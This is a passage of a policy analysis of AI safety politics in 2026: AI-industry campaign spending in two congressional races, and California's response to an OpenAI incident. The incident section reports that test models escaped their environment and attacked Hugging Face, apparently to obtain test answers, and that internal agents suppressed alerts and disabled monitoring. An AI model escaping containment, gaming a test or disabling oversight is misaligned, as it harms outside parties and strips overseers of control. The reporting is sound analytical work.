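Donors also report their own employers, and some leave the field blank or give outdated information. Transformer found $17,500 in donations from someone listed at OpenAI who had left for Anthropic in 2024. Employer data can miss donations from spouses too. The tracker shows $12.5 million for Leading the Future, half of what the Brockmans gave, presumably because Anna Brockman does not work at OpenAI.

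Some political nonprofits do not have to name their donors. Both Guardrails Alliance and Public First have such a nonprofit alongside their super PACs, so an employee who wanted to avoid a manager's attention could give there instead. Such gifts would make the public donation totals too low, particularly for OpenAI, where employees had more reason to hide their support for Bores.

Federal filings also exclude donations to state campaigns, which are the donations most relevant to state laws. Beale (2026), in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, reports that the money went to candidates and committees while state legislators were considering AI safety rules. The article appeared in the NewBostonPost, a conservative outlet with little sympathy for Democrats who take technology money. The sum is still notable because state legislative races cost far less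 than congressional ones. The donations do not show that anyone changed a vote, since donors often support politicians who already agree with them.

### Who paid for the two super PAC networks

Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, also name Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale as a funder. The network says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead with a single national framework.

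Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Public First, which he and his allies set up to counter Leading the Future. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) reports that Public First also wants federal regulation but opposes pre-emption of state laws until the federal rules are strong enough to replace them. The networks therefore disagree mainly about what happens to laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act in the meantime.

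Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit in February 2026. Carson told Brown and colleagues that he had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations by then, and that the fight was between "two philosophical movements" with wealthy supporters on each side. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. Even with that condition, a group that receives $20 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining money on candidates.

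OpenAI has publicly distanced itself from Leading the Future. It said in a statement on its political advocacy that it had not donated to any super PAC and that Brockman's giving was personal. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told Hadas Gold of CNN that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a company spokesperson confirming that Lehane was consulted when the super PAC was starting up.

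### Alex Bores loses in New York

Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would target Bores, a month before Governor Hochul signed his RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a wealthy part of Manhattan so heavily Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to win the seat.

Published totals for the race vary because reporters counted different groups. Sledge found in federal records that the two networks had together spent $21.3 million. Pho and Waldron put the Public First network's share at $13 million, which leaves about $8 million for Leading the Future. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) and the New York political magazine City & State (2026) also report about $8 million spent against Bores. Their totals for spending in his favour are higher because they include other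 groups, such as a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic.

| Source of the count | For Bores | Against Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, a week before the vote | More than $10 million, plus a $3.5 million pledge from Larsen | $7.6 million |
| Pho and Waldron and Sledge, the two networks only | $13 million | About $8 million |
| City & State, citing Politico | About $18 million | About $8 million |
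| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million |
| Leading the Future, quoted by Janssen | $21 million | Not given |

On 23 June 2026 Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly. With 85 per cent of the vote counted, Lasher led by 39 per cent to 35, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

Bores, a legislator who regulated AI, lost after opponents spent $8 million on advertising against him. But groups supporting him spent considerably more than that, so if outside money had decided the race, he should have won. Lasher was also the retiring congressman's chosen successor, according to the headline of NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him. Rogelberg writes that Lasher had been the favourite.

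The attacks may even have helped Bores attract donors and votes. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that he became nationally prominent as Leading the Future's main target. A single race cannot show how he would have done if both networks had stayed out.

The result also changed little for AI policy. Leading the Future had spent $8 million on the race, but Lasher favoured regulation too. He had supported the RAISE Act, and in his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. Before the vote, Carson had called Lasher "very good on AI issues too" and said his own group would win either way.

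### Scott Wiener wins in San Francisco

Wiener ran for the seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. She endorsed Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reported that Wiener beat Chan in November 2026.

Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, count at least $18 million in spending for Wiener and $5 million for Chan. Some of Wiener's support came from the AI safety side. Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, reports that Public First's nonprofit put another $3 million behind him in October, possibly more than Chan's entire campaign had.

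But Wiener had built a political career on housing long before he wrote about AI, and he had other wealthy supporters. By spring, people connected to real estate had given him more than $123,000, a little under 5 per cent of what he had raised from individuals, according to The Real Deal (2026), a property magazine. Anthropic's employees had given him more than $110,000 by the end of March. Larsen gave his campaign $7,000 and put $100,000 into a super PAC supporting him, according to the left-wing local site 48 Hills (2026).

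Much of the money on the other side came from Saikat Chakrabarti, a progressive who had made a fortune in technology. He put nearly $10 million into his own campaign in the June primary, according to Mission Local (2026). After losing, he spent another $1.4 million over the summer on Chan and candidates elsewhere, according to *Saikat Chakrabarti is still pumping money into SF’s left* (Gazetteer SF, 2026). Most of the labour unions also backed Chan. She raised more than Wiener in the third quarter, but he kept a $3 million lead overall, according to *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant* (Gilman and Zhou, 2026).

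Wiener's victory is therefore no better a test of the influence of AI money than Bores's defeat. Wiener was better known, started earlier and had the larger campaign, so he might well have won without Public First. His victory does show that a legislator can write two frontier AI bills, make enemies of several large companies and still win a seat in Congress.

### National spending and state lobbying

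By October, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on federal candidates in the 2026 elections, according to figures given to Axios and reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The total includes gifts from researchers such as Cerón Uribe and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research. It also includes Guardrails Alliance, which technology workers and unions launched in June with $5 million, according to *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026). The group had raised $11.7 million by October.

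*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the Campaign Legal Center, gives a much larger figure of more than $180 million. The center, which campaigns for limits on political money, added up what AI companies, executives and investors had given to political groups rather than what those groups had spent. It also counted Anthropic and its opponents as one industry. That makes sense if the worry is that rich companies drown out everyone else, but the total doesn't show that much of the money supported opposing policies.

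Leading the Future spent less in the autumn than its critics had feared. It still had more than $31 million at mid-year, but Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general elections. Campaign finance experts told him the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become with voters, particularly because of data centres.

Lobbying figures for the states are far smaller and less complete. In Albany, the American Innovators Network's lobbying contracts for 2025 were worth about a thirtieth of what Leading the Future spent on one primary. In Sacramento, companies and trade associations must report their total lobbying payments and the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill. A company that reports lobbying on SB 53 and forty other bills may have spent almost none of its lobbying money on SB 53, or nearly all of it.

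### Conviction, rivalry or deterrence

The OpenAI employees' donations are the best evidence that employees gave out of conviction. These donors opposed a cause that their president had funded with millions of dollars, and they had little to gain financially from Bores. Cerón Uribe called his donation to Guardrails Alliance an "easy" decision because it was pushing back against Brockman and other billionaires, according to an article republished by the Center for Political Accountability (2026). Anthropic's employees may have been just as sincere, but their donations also matched their company's policy and perhaps its interests.

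Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Pho and Waldron that such employees can disagree with their employers more easily because they are hard to replace and presumably have secure jobs. OpenAI fired three safety researchers less than two months later, so such jobs may have been less secure than she assumed.

OpenAI's staff may have had more effect by arguing with Brockman than by donating. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages about Brockman's political giving. Curi reports that he withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of an internal revolt. The withdrawn sum is more than 40 times what OpenAI's employees gave to the candidates and groups in the table. But by then Leading the Future's money had become a liability for some candidates who received it, and Brockman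 may have doubted that another $25 million would help much.

Leading the Future attributes the spending to a business rivalry. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds were trying to send Bores to Congress. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate in the primary, told Bores that he was caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic's $20 million and Larsen's investment in the company make this explanation plausible. The RAISE Act applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI, but a company that already meets most of a law's requirements may gain if its competitors have to meet them too.

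OpenAI employees gave to the same candidates as Anthropic employees. Rivalry between the companies does not explain this, since the OpenAI employees would have been helping a competitor and lowering the value of their own shares. Leading the Future did not fully share OpenAI's position on the Illinois bill. OpenAI supported the bill, including its compulsory audit. Gizmodo reports that Build American AI, the network's affiliated nonprofit, also supported the bill but criticised the audit, warning that it could become politicised. It announced this on 28 May, too late to help, since the Illinois legislature had passed the bill the day before.

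Bores's campaign thought the spending against him was meant to frighten other politicians. Alyssa Cass, one of his strategists, told Janssen that the industry wanted members of Congress to see "complete political destruction" as the result of regulating AI. Although Adam Kovacevich's trade group had asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, he gave a similar account. He told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending signals, with Leading the Future warning politicians not to regulate without the industry's input and Public First promising support to those who did.

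Leading the Future does not appear to have deterred legislators much. Illinois passed SB 315 almost unanimously while the campaign against Bores was under way, and in December California senators introduced bills stricter than anything Bores had proposed. Leading the Future also prompted donations to the other side. Larsen said he got involved because of threats to make examples of candidates. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began donating after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising, because he did not want politicians to be afraid to speak.

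Deterrence is still the hardest of the three explanations to rule out, because it would mainly affect legislators who never introduced a bill. A legislator in a competitive district who was considering a bill in early 2026 could see that Bores faced millions of dollars in attacks, but could not count on Public First to spend even more in response. If that legislator chose another subject, no campaign filing would record that decision.

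## Positions before and after OpenAI's July 2026 incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI models it was testing had left their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident. Within five months, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI and state senators had introduced the strictest AI safety bills so far.

Some politicians and companies changed their positions after 21 July, but others had already done so, and one of the strictest new bills addresses a different danger from what went wrong at OpenAI. This evidence only partly supports the idea that accidents move politicians more than experts do.

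### Who changed position

| | Before 21 July 2026 | After 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 (August 2024); did not oppose SB 53 (2025); supported Illinois's audit bill (May 2026) | Asked California to strengthen SB 53 (21 August); supported two audit laws (9 September); objected to the state's lawsuit (16 November) |
| Anthropic | Thought the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs (August 2024); endorsed SB 53 (September 2025); supported Illinois's audit bill (May 2026) | Disclosed similar escapes (within days); endorsed the employees' letter on pacing (late July); adopted a waiting period for new models (30 November) |
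| California's legislature | Passed SB 1047 (August 2024) and SB 53 (September 2025); members promoted two audit bills (June 2026) | Passed the audit bills (by the end of August); members introduced bills to restrict self-improving AI (7 December) |
| Governor Newsom | Vetoed SB 1047 (September 2024); signed SB 53 (September 2025) | Signed the audit bills (9 September); recommended shutdown powers and limits on self-improvement (18 November) |
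| Attorney General Bonta | Became responsible for enforcing SB 53 (January 2026) | Announced an investigation of OpenAI (September); sued it (16 November); sponsored a bill on self-improving AI (7 December) |
| Representative Ro Khanna | Objected to SB 1047 (2024) | Proposed a federal ban on self-improving AI (September) |

The legislature's position changed least. It had passed SB 1047 by large majorities in 2024, when the bill's supporters had to rely mainly on forecasts, so most members had been persuaded without an accident.

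Newsom and Khanna, who had resisted SB 1047, changed their positions more. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Khanna's proposed bill would prohibit self-improving AI until the federal government had safeguards in place, and would create criminal penalties. These measures are stricter than anything in SB 1047.

Accidents may therefore matter most to politicians who had doubted the experts. But in those two years, besides the attack on Hugging Face, models became much more capable and AI became unpopular with voters. Newsroom America also mentions dozens of incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

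### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It was the first major lab to ask for changes to the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a company's internal security.

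Constantin exaggerates the change by describing SB 53 as a law that OpenAI "once fought". OpenAI fought SB 1047, but its chief strategy officer said it had not opposed SB 53. It had also supported Illinois's audit requirement about two months before the announcement. The attack therefore cannot be why OpenAI came to accept state regulation, but it is probably why the company wanted rules for models still in testing.

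SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed, would have introduced such rules two years earlier, including a duty to report any incident in which a model acting on its own demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill might well have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's own proposal was narrower. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face attack almost exactly but leaves out some warning signs. In October, for example, OpenAI reported that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That can happen without a breach at another organisation, so OpenAI's definition might not cover it.

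The request also came late, because the legislature had only until 31 August to pass bills that year. OpenAI may have learned from the accident, or it may have hoped that a modest amendment would prevent a stricter bill. A general rule would also have made its competitors pay for monitoring that OpenAI was already adding. Whatever its motive, OpenAI had a good argument that the rule should cover every large developer, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes.

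### Two audit laws that were already on their way

Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors on 9 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that SB 813 sets criteria for choosing independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may assess whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law.

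In *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*, Webster (2026) reported on 18 June that the lawmakers who wrote these laws were already promoting them together. This was before the attack, although the timing makes the laws look like a response to it. Senator Jerry McNerney had introduced SB 813 in early 2025, with Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, as its sponsor. Fathom said that legislators had voted "overwhelmingly" for the bill, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*.

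The idea of private regulators dates to at least 2019, when Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, and Gillian Hadfield, one of its policy advisers, proposed that governments license private bodies to regulate AI companies. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield was one of the experts who advised on Newsom's recommendations in November 2026. SB 813 resembles their proposal, but that alone doesn't show that Fathom or McNerney took the idea from them.

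The incident may still have helped the bills when they reached Newsom. OpenAI announced its support on the day he signed them, too late to influence a vote, though it may have told his office earlier. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing and it did not want separate Californian ones. That objection has little to do with how dangerous the models are, so the attack gave the group no reason to drop it.

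Newsom might well have signed SB 813 even without the attack, because the verification it sets up is voluntary. The legislature was also passing AI bills on subjects unrelated to the attack. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes one that would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker.

News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported on 6 October that many legislators were still learning about the auditors' job and its pitfalls. Peter Haas's theory of epistemic communities would predict that experts have the most influence in this situation. A legislature can decide without expert help that it wants audits, but it has to ask specialists what a good audit involves.

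### The Midas Project's complaint

On 14 September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year by not following the safety rules it had published in May in its Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini reports that OpenAI promised in the framework to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign it to one of three tiers for each risk.

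The Midas Project found none of those tiers in the reports OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyberattacks. But according to the Midas Project, the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied, and that the newer framework explains how its existing practices meet specific legal requirements. This answer is weak if the framework promised separate ratings. It would be stronger if OpenAI had assigned the tiers internally and never promised to publish them, although SB 53 also requires a public summary of the company's risk assessments.

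One of the alleged violations came before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack did not create the complaint, but it made a missing assessment of loss of control much more newsworthy. The complaint also shows how SB 53 can help outsiders. The Midas Project did not need an informant because it could compare two sets of public documents.

But the group has to rely on the attorney general to sue, and even at SB 53's maximum penalty, three violations would cost OpenAI only $3 million.

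### The state's lawsuit

Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its safety practices. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators.

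Bonta sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers activities that interfere with rights the whole community shares. Both laws are much older than SB 53, and he made no separate claim under it. He could still do so, since he said in December that his office was monitoring compliance with SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities Bonta sued, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits from them, and these orders would probably matter more to the company.

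OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also said it had notified the affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

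Pusateri had a point about the other labs, since Anthropic and Meta had also lost control of models. But his reply did not address Bonta's allegation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information."

The lawsuit is the clearest effect of the incident, because California Attorney General Bonta had no such case beforehand, but lab employees also helped him make the case. In the complaint, he quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Boone reports that he also cites OpenAI's October report on disabled monitoring and a later research report in which the company found that more capable models were harder to supervise. OpenAI's researchers gave the state evidence by publishing their work, and Newsom's working group had similarly drawn evidence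 from the labs' test results in 2025.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, but over harm its chatbot had allegedly done to children and other users. OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco gave Bonta an obvious reason to act first, so California's interest in loss of control may not be due to its local experts.

### The bills of December 2026

Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, is the author of the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsor. Bonta said the bill would address underlying problems that had led to his lawsuit, according to Focal News. The bill would:

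- require leading developers to report every month how much computing power they use for safety work and how much for making models more capable, with independent evaluators checking the figures;
- limit the share of computing power that the largest companies devote to self-improving AI, though reports differ on when;
- make companies wait before using a new model internally to train other models;
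- let the Office of Emergency Services restrict automated AI research, delay the internal use of new models, or make developers spend part of their computing power on reducing risks.

Becker said the bill would cover five labs but did not name them. Focal News reports that the cost of independent evaluation was still unclear.

A cap on self-improvement would be hard to enforce. An engineer who asks a model to correct training code is arguably using AI to build its successor, so the state would have to decide where ordinary programming ends. Capping the share of computing power used for self-improvement also would not limit the total amount. If the cap were 10 per cent, a company that doubled its computing power could also double its work on self-improvement. The office could respond by lowering the cap every quarter, but only if the monthly reports were accurate.

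Besides his bill to pause self-improving AI, McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, introduced one that would require continuous oversight by outside evaluators of the kind SB 813 created. The oversight bill appears to be the ASSURE Act. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the act would also extend state regulation to more companies and to model development. *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises a report in The Wall Street Journal, adds that state officials could stop a model's training in an emergency.

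Trade associations will probably oppose these bills. In September, the Business Software Alliance objected even to a voluntary verification system, and TechNet fought Illinois's yearly audit. Permanent auditors inside companies would be a much greater burden. OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to predict, because both have supported audits and called for ways to control the pace of AI development, but neither has asked a state to set that pace.

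### Where the proposals came from

The table compares the main ideas in the December bills with earlier proposals from before and after OpenAI's announcement.

| Idea | Before 21 July 2026 | After 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors | SB 1047 (2024), SB 813 (2025), Illinois's SB 315 (May 2026) | Newsom's recommendations (18 November) |
| Rules for models in training | SB 1047 (2024) | OpenAI's request (21 August), Newsom's recommendations |
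| Emergency shutdown | SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut down their own models | Newsom's recommendations, which would let the state order a shutdown |
| Limits on self-improving AI | Not in the Californian, New York or Illinois laws | The employees' letter (28 July), Khanna's proposal (September), Newsom's recommendations |
| Waiting before internal use of a new model | SB 53 required only confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Anthropic's waiting period (30 November) |
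| Computing power for safety | An appeal by researchers (2023) | Not in Newsom's published summary |

The appeal in the last row is *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), in which Bengio, Hinton, Hadfield and others asked companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Becker's bill would measure computing power rather than money, so the two proposals are only loosely comparable.

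The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is a more likely influence on the bill. Senator Josh Becker announced the bill as "AI pacing legislation", which suggests that his office knew of the letter or the discussion around it, although "pacing" had become a common term by December. The letter contained no cap on computing power, so someone else had to turn its general request for federal help into clauses.

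Newsom's recommendations come closer to Becker's bill because they included a power to cap the development and use of self-improving AI. His administration published them 16 days before Becker announced his bill. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project publicly welcomed the recommendations and urged Newsom and the legislature to turn them into law. The Secure AI Project then sponsored a bill to enact some of them. The administration had consulted the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that would run Becker's cap. Becker may have taken the idea from the recommendations, or his sponsors may have suggested it to the administration earlier.

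The advisers behind the recommendations were less local than Newsom's 2025 working group, which drew mostly on Stanford and Berkeley. Of the four experts Newsroom America names, Rob Reich works at Stanford, Hadfield at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, and Alondra Nelson at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The fourth, Jason Goldman, is on the board of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity.

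The waiting period is the hardest idea to trace. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced what he called an experiment: Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Four days later, Becker announced his bill, which included a mandatory wait closely resembling Anthropic's. He could have added it after Amodei's announcement, but his office was probably already drafting the bill by then. Anthropic may have known what the bill would contain, or both may have heard the idea from the same researchers. If Becker did copy Anthropic, his bill would, like SB 53, turn something the company already did into law.

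### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon's theory of policymaking gives both accidents and experts a role. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he studied how health and transport proposals gained attention in Washington. He described three processes that run largely independently: officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood changes. Advocates can bring the three together during short periods called policy windows.

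An accident or an election can open a policy window, an opportunity for advocates to push their proposals. Advocates need a proposal ready because the window may close before they can write one. Kingdon also found that a disaster rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself and usually has to strengthen a concern officials already have.

Safety groups had spent more than two years asking for outside audits, and California had just passed SB 813, which created evaluators that McNerney's new bill could use. The attack on Hugging Face gave legislators a new reason to make audits compulsory. They also had a new session and an incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, who had promised to act quickly. Either might have given the audit proposals a chance of passing without the attack.

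The content of Becker's bill also counts against the view that accidents matter more than experts. The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test, not designing their successors, and Hugging Face thinks they were trying to get the answers. A legislator who knew only about the attack would probably have written rules on test environments, monitoring and disclosure, much as OpenAI proposed. Becker's bill is mainly about self-improving AI, which had worried lab employees and safety researchers for other reasons. The attack may have made him more willing to listen, but someone must have persuaded him that self-improvement was the danger to regulate.

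Kingdon's theory is easy to apply after the fact, since one can say the window was open if a bill passes and had closed if it fails. Testing the theory here would require knowing when Becker and his sponsors started work. If he had already decided before 21 July to introduce the bill, he did not need the incident to prompt him. If Encode and the Secure AI Project had no plan to limit self-improvement until that autumn, the incident produced a new proposal instead of helping an existing one.

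The public record doesn't show whether the call for a cap began before or after the incident. The employees' letter, with more than a thousand signatures, appeared a week after OpenAI's announcement, but its organisers may well have started collecting them earlier. On audits, the record clearly supports Kingdon, because the proposals came before the incident.

Kingdon's theory suggests that the bills have the best chance early in 2027, while legislators remember the attack and Becerra is new in office. If the bills failed that year and then passed easily in 2028, without another accident or a change in politics, the theory would look much weaker.

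SB 1047 is already a difficult case for the theory, because both houses passed it in 2024 although no comparable accident had occurred. If the release of a popular product, such as ChatGPT in late 2022, counts as an event that opens a policy window, the theory could explain almost any AI bill.

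## Studies of the communities themselves

Kingdon's theory assumes that specialists have proposals ready when a policy window opens. Social scientists and journalists have studied what AI specialists believe, who pays them and how they check one another's work. Most of these studies do not mention state laws, but they bear on whether the people who argued over SB 1047 and later bills were communities of experts in Haas's sense or simply two sides in a political fight.

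### Belfield on activism from 2013 to 2019

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) tries to explain why people who worked on AI had been so successful at political campaigning. Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he knew many of these campaigns from the inside. He included researchers, engineers, students and campaigners in the community.

His cases mostly involved companies and international bodies. AI researchers helped put autonomous weapons on the agenda of United Nations arms talks, and about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a letter about them. In 2018, 50 academics boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university, over its links with an arms company, and KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. The same year, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, an AI contract with the Pentagon, and Google decided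 not to renew it. Letters against technology companies' work for US immigration agencies had no such clear result.

Belfield offered two explanations of how AI researchers could have influence. They could influence officials as an epistemic community, because officials needed their knowledge, and employers as scarce workers who would be hard to replace. For the first explanation, he used five conditions from Cross's 2013 article on epistemic communities.

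| Condition for influence | What Belfield expected in 2020 | What happened with state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| The subject is uncertain and politically important | Would continue | Continued |
| Experts have access to decision-makers | Would continue | Wiener met lab employees; Newsom commissioned a report from professors |
| The subject is technical, with respected data | Data would improve | Better data on what models can do, but none on how likely a catastrophe is |
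| Experts act early or on technical details | Would become harder | Researchers helped start SB 1047; lab employees' late appeal to Newsom failed |
| Experts are credible and more united than their rivals | Unclear | Researchers split publicly over SB 1047 |

Belfield expected the community's opportunities for influence to shrink but not disappear. He could not predict whether its members would stay united, and he was right to treat this as a key question, because SB 1047 divided them. In most of the cases he studied, researchers were in conflict with governments, generals or managers rather than with one another.

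### The bargaining power of scarce staff

Bargaining power depends on how much each side would lose if they failed to agree. AI companies relied on highly skilled people who were hard to replace, and in 2020 estimates of their number worldwide ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. Belfield also cited a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. AI workers' main weaknesses were the lack of unions and the non-disclosure agreements that limited what they could say even after leaving. OpenAI's exit terms, which became public in 2024, were an extreme example.

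Staff still had some of this power in 2026, when an employee revolt at OpenAI helped persuade Greg Brockman to withdraw a planned $25 million political donation. But OpenAI also fired three safety researchers that autumn. A company can lose three people far more easily than several hundred, so scarcity probably protects employees only when many of them act together.

This explanation fits company decisions better than state laws. Employees can refuse to work for Google, but they have no comparable threat against a governor. They might still influence a law by changing what their employer lobbies for. OpenAI went from opposing SB 1047 to supporting audits in Illinois, but there is no public evidence that its staff caused the change.

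Lab employees may also be losing their leverage. Belfield worried that universities would train enough graduates to make existing staff less scarce. The people who signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 thought companies might be close to automating AI research. If they were right, their employers would soon need them much less, and such a letter would be easier to ignore.

### Ahmed and colleagues on the safety community

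*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) covers a narrower group, the people who want to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. Many of them draw on effective altruism and on longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority. According to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed had noticed how tight-knit the group was while she was a graduate student at Berkeley. She and her colleagues began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field.

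"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" examines four activities that hold the community together: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. It uses an imaginary computer science student to show how the community can influence a person's career, friendships and reading. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and starts following online forums. The student then takes a job building language models, hoping to reduce the risks they pose, and in the evenings reads safety papers posted on the same forums.

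According to Ahmed and colleagues, the community has influence because its members work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. A legislator might therefore hear the same argument from a nonprofit, a professor and a lab employee, and mistake it for three independent opinions. In an intellectual monoculture, people share the same reading, friends and funders, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

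Ahmed also complained about disclosure. She told Hendrix that she and some colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Some professors had used money from Bankman-Fried's fund to buy out of their teaching without asking what the fund's donors wanted to achieve. Such habits make it hard for a legislator to notice that several witnesses share a background.

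The study is better evidence of how the community reproduces its ideas than of how the community affects any law. It calls the group one coherent epistemic community, but its definition of that term requires only shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Haas's definition also requires common beliefs about causes and a common policy aim, so a group could meet the study's definition without meeting his.

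Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, gives a less suspicious account. He points out that people concerned about AI safety come from many countries and professions, and that some would lose money if governments regulated AI strictly. But his community is more diverse partly because he defines it more broadly, including people who share some of its worries but have never called themselves members.

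### Why safety researchers work apart

Later reporting supports much of Ahmed and her colleagues' account. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field in which friends, partners and former colleagues work at neighbouring nonprofits, funders and labs, many of them in Berkeley and San Francisco. Transformer receives most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

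The researchers worked this way for practical reasons. Most academics dismissed their concerns until recently, universities cannot afford to train frontier models, and journals publish slowly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Many researchers therefore post their work on the forum LessWrong, where they quickly get detailed comments, mostly from people who share their assumptions.

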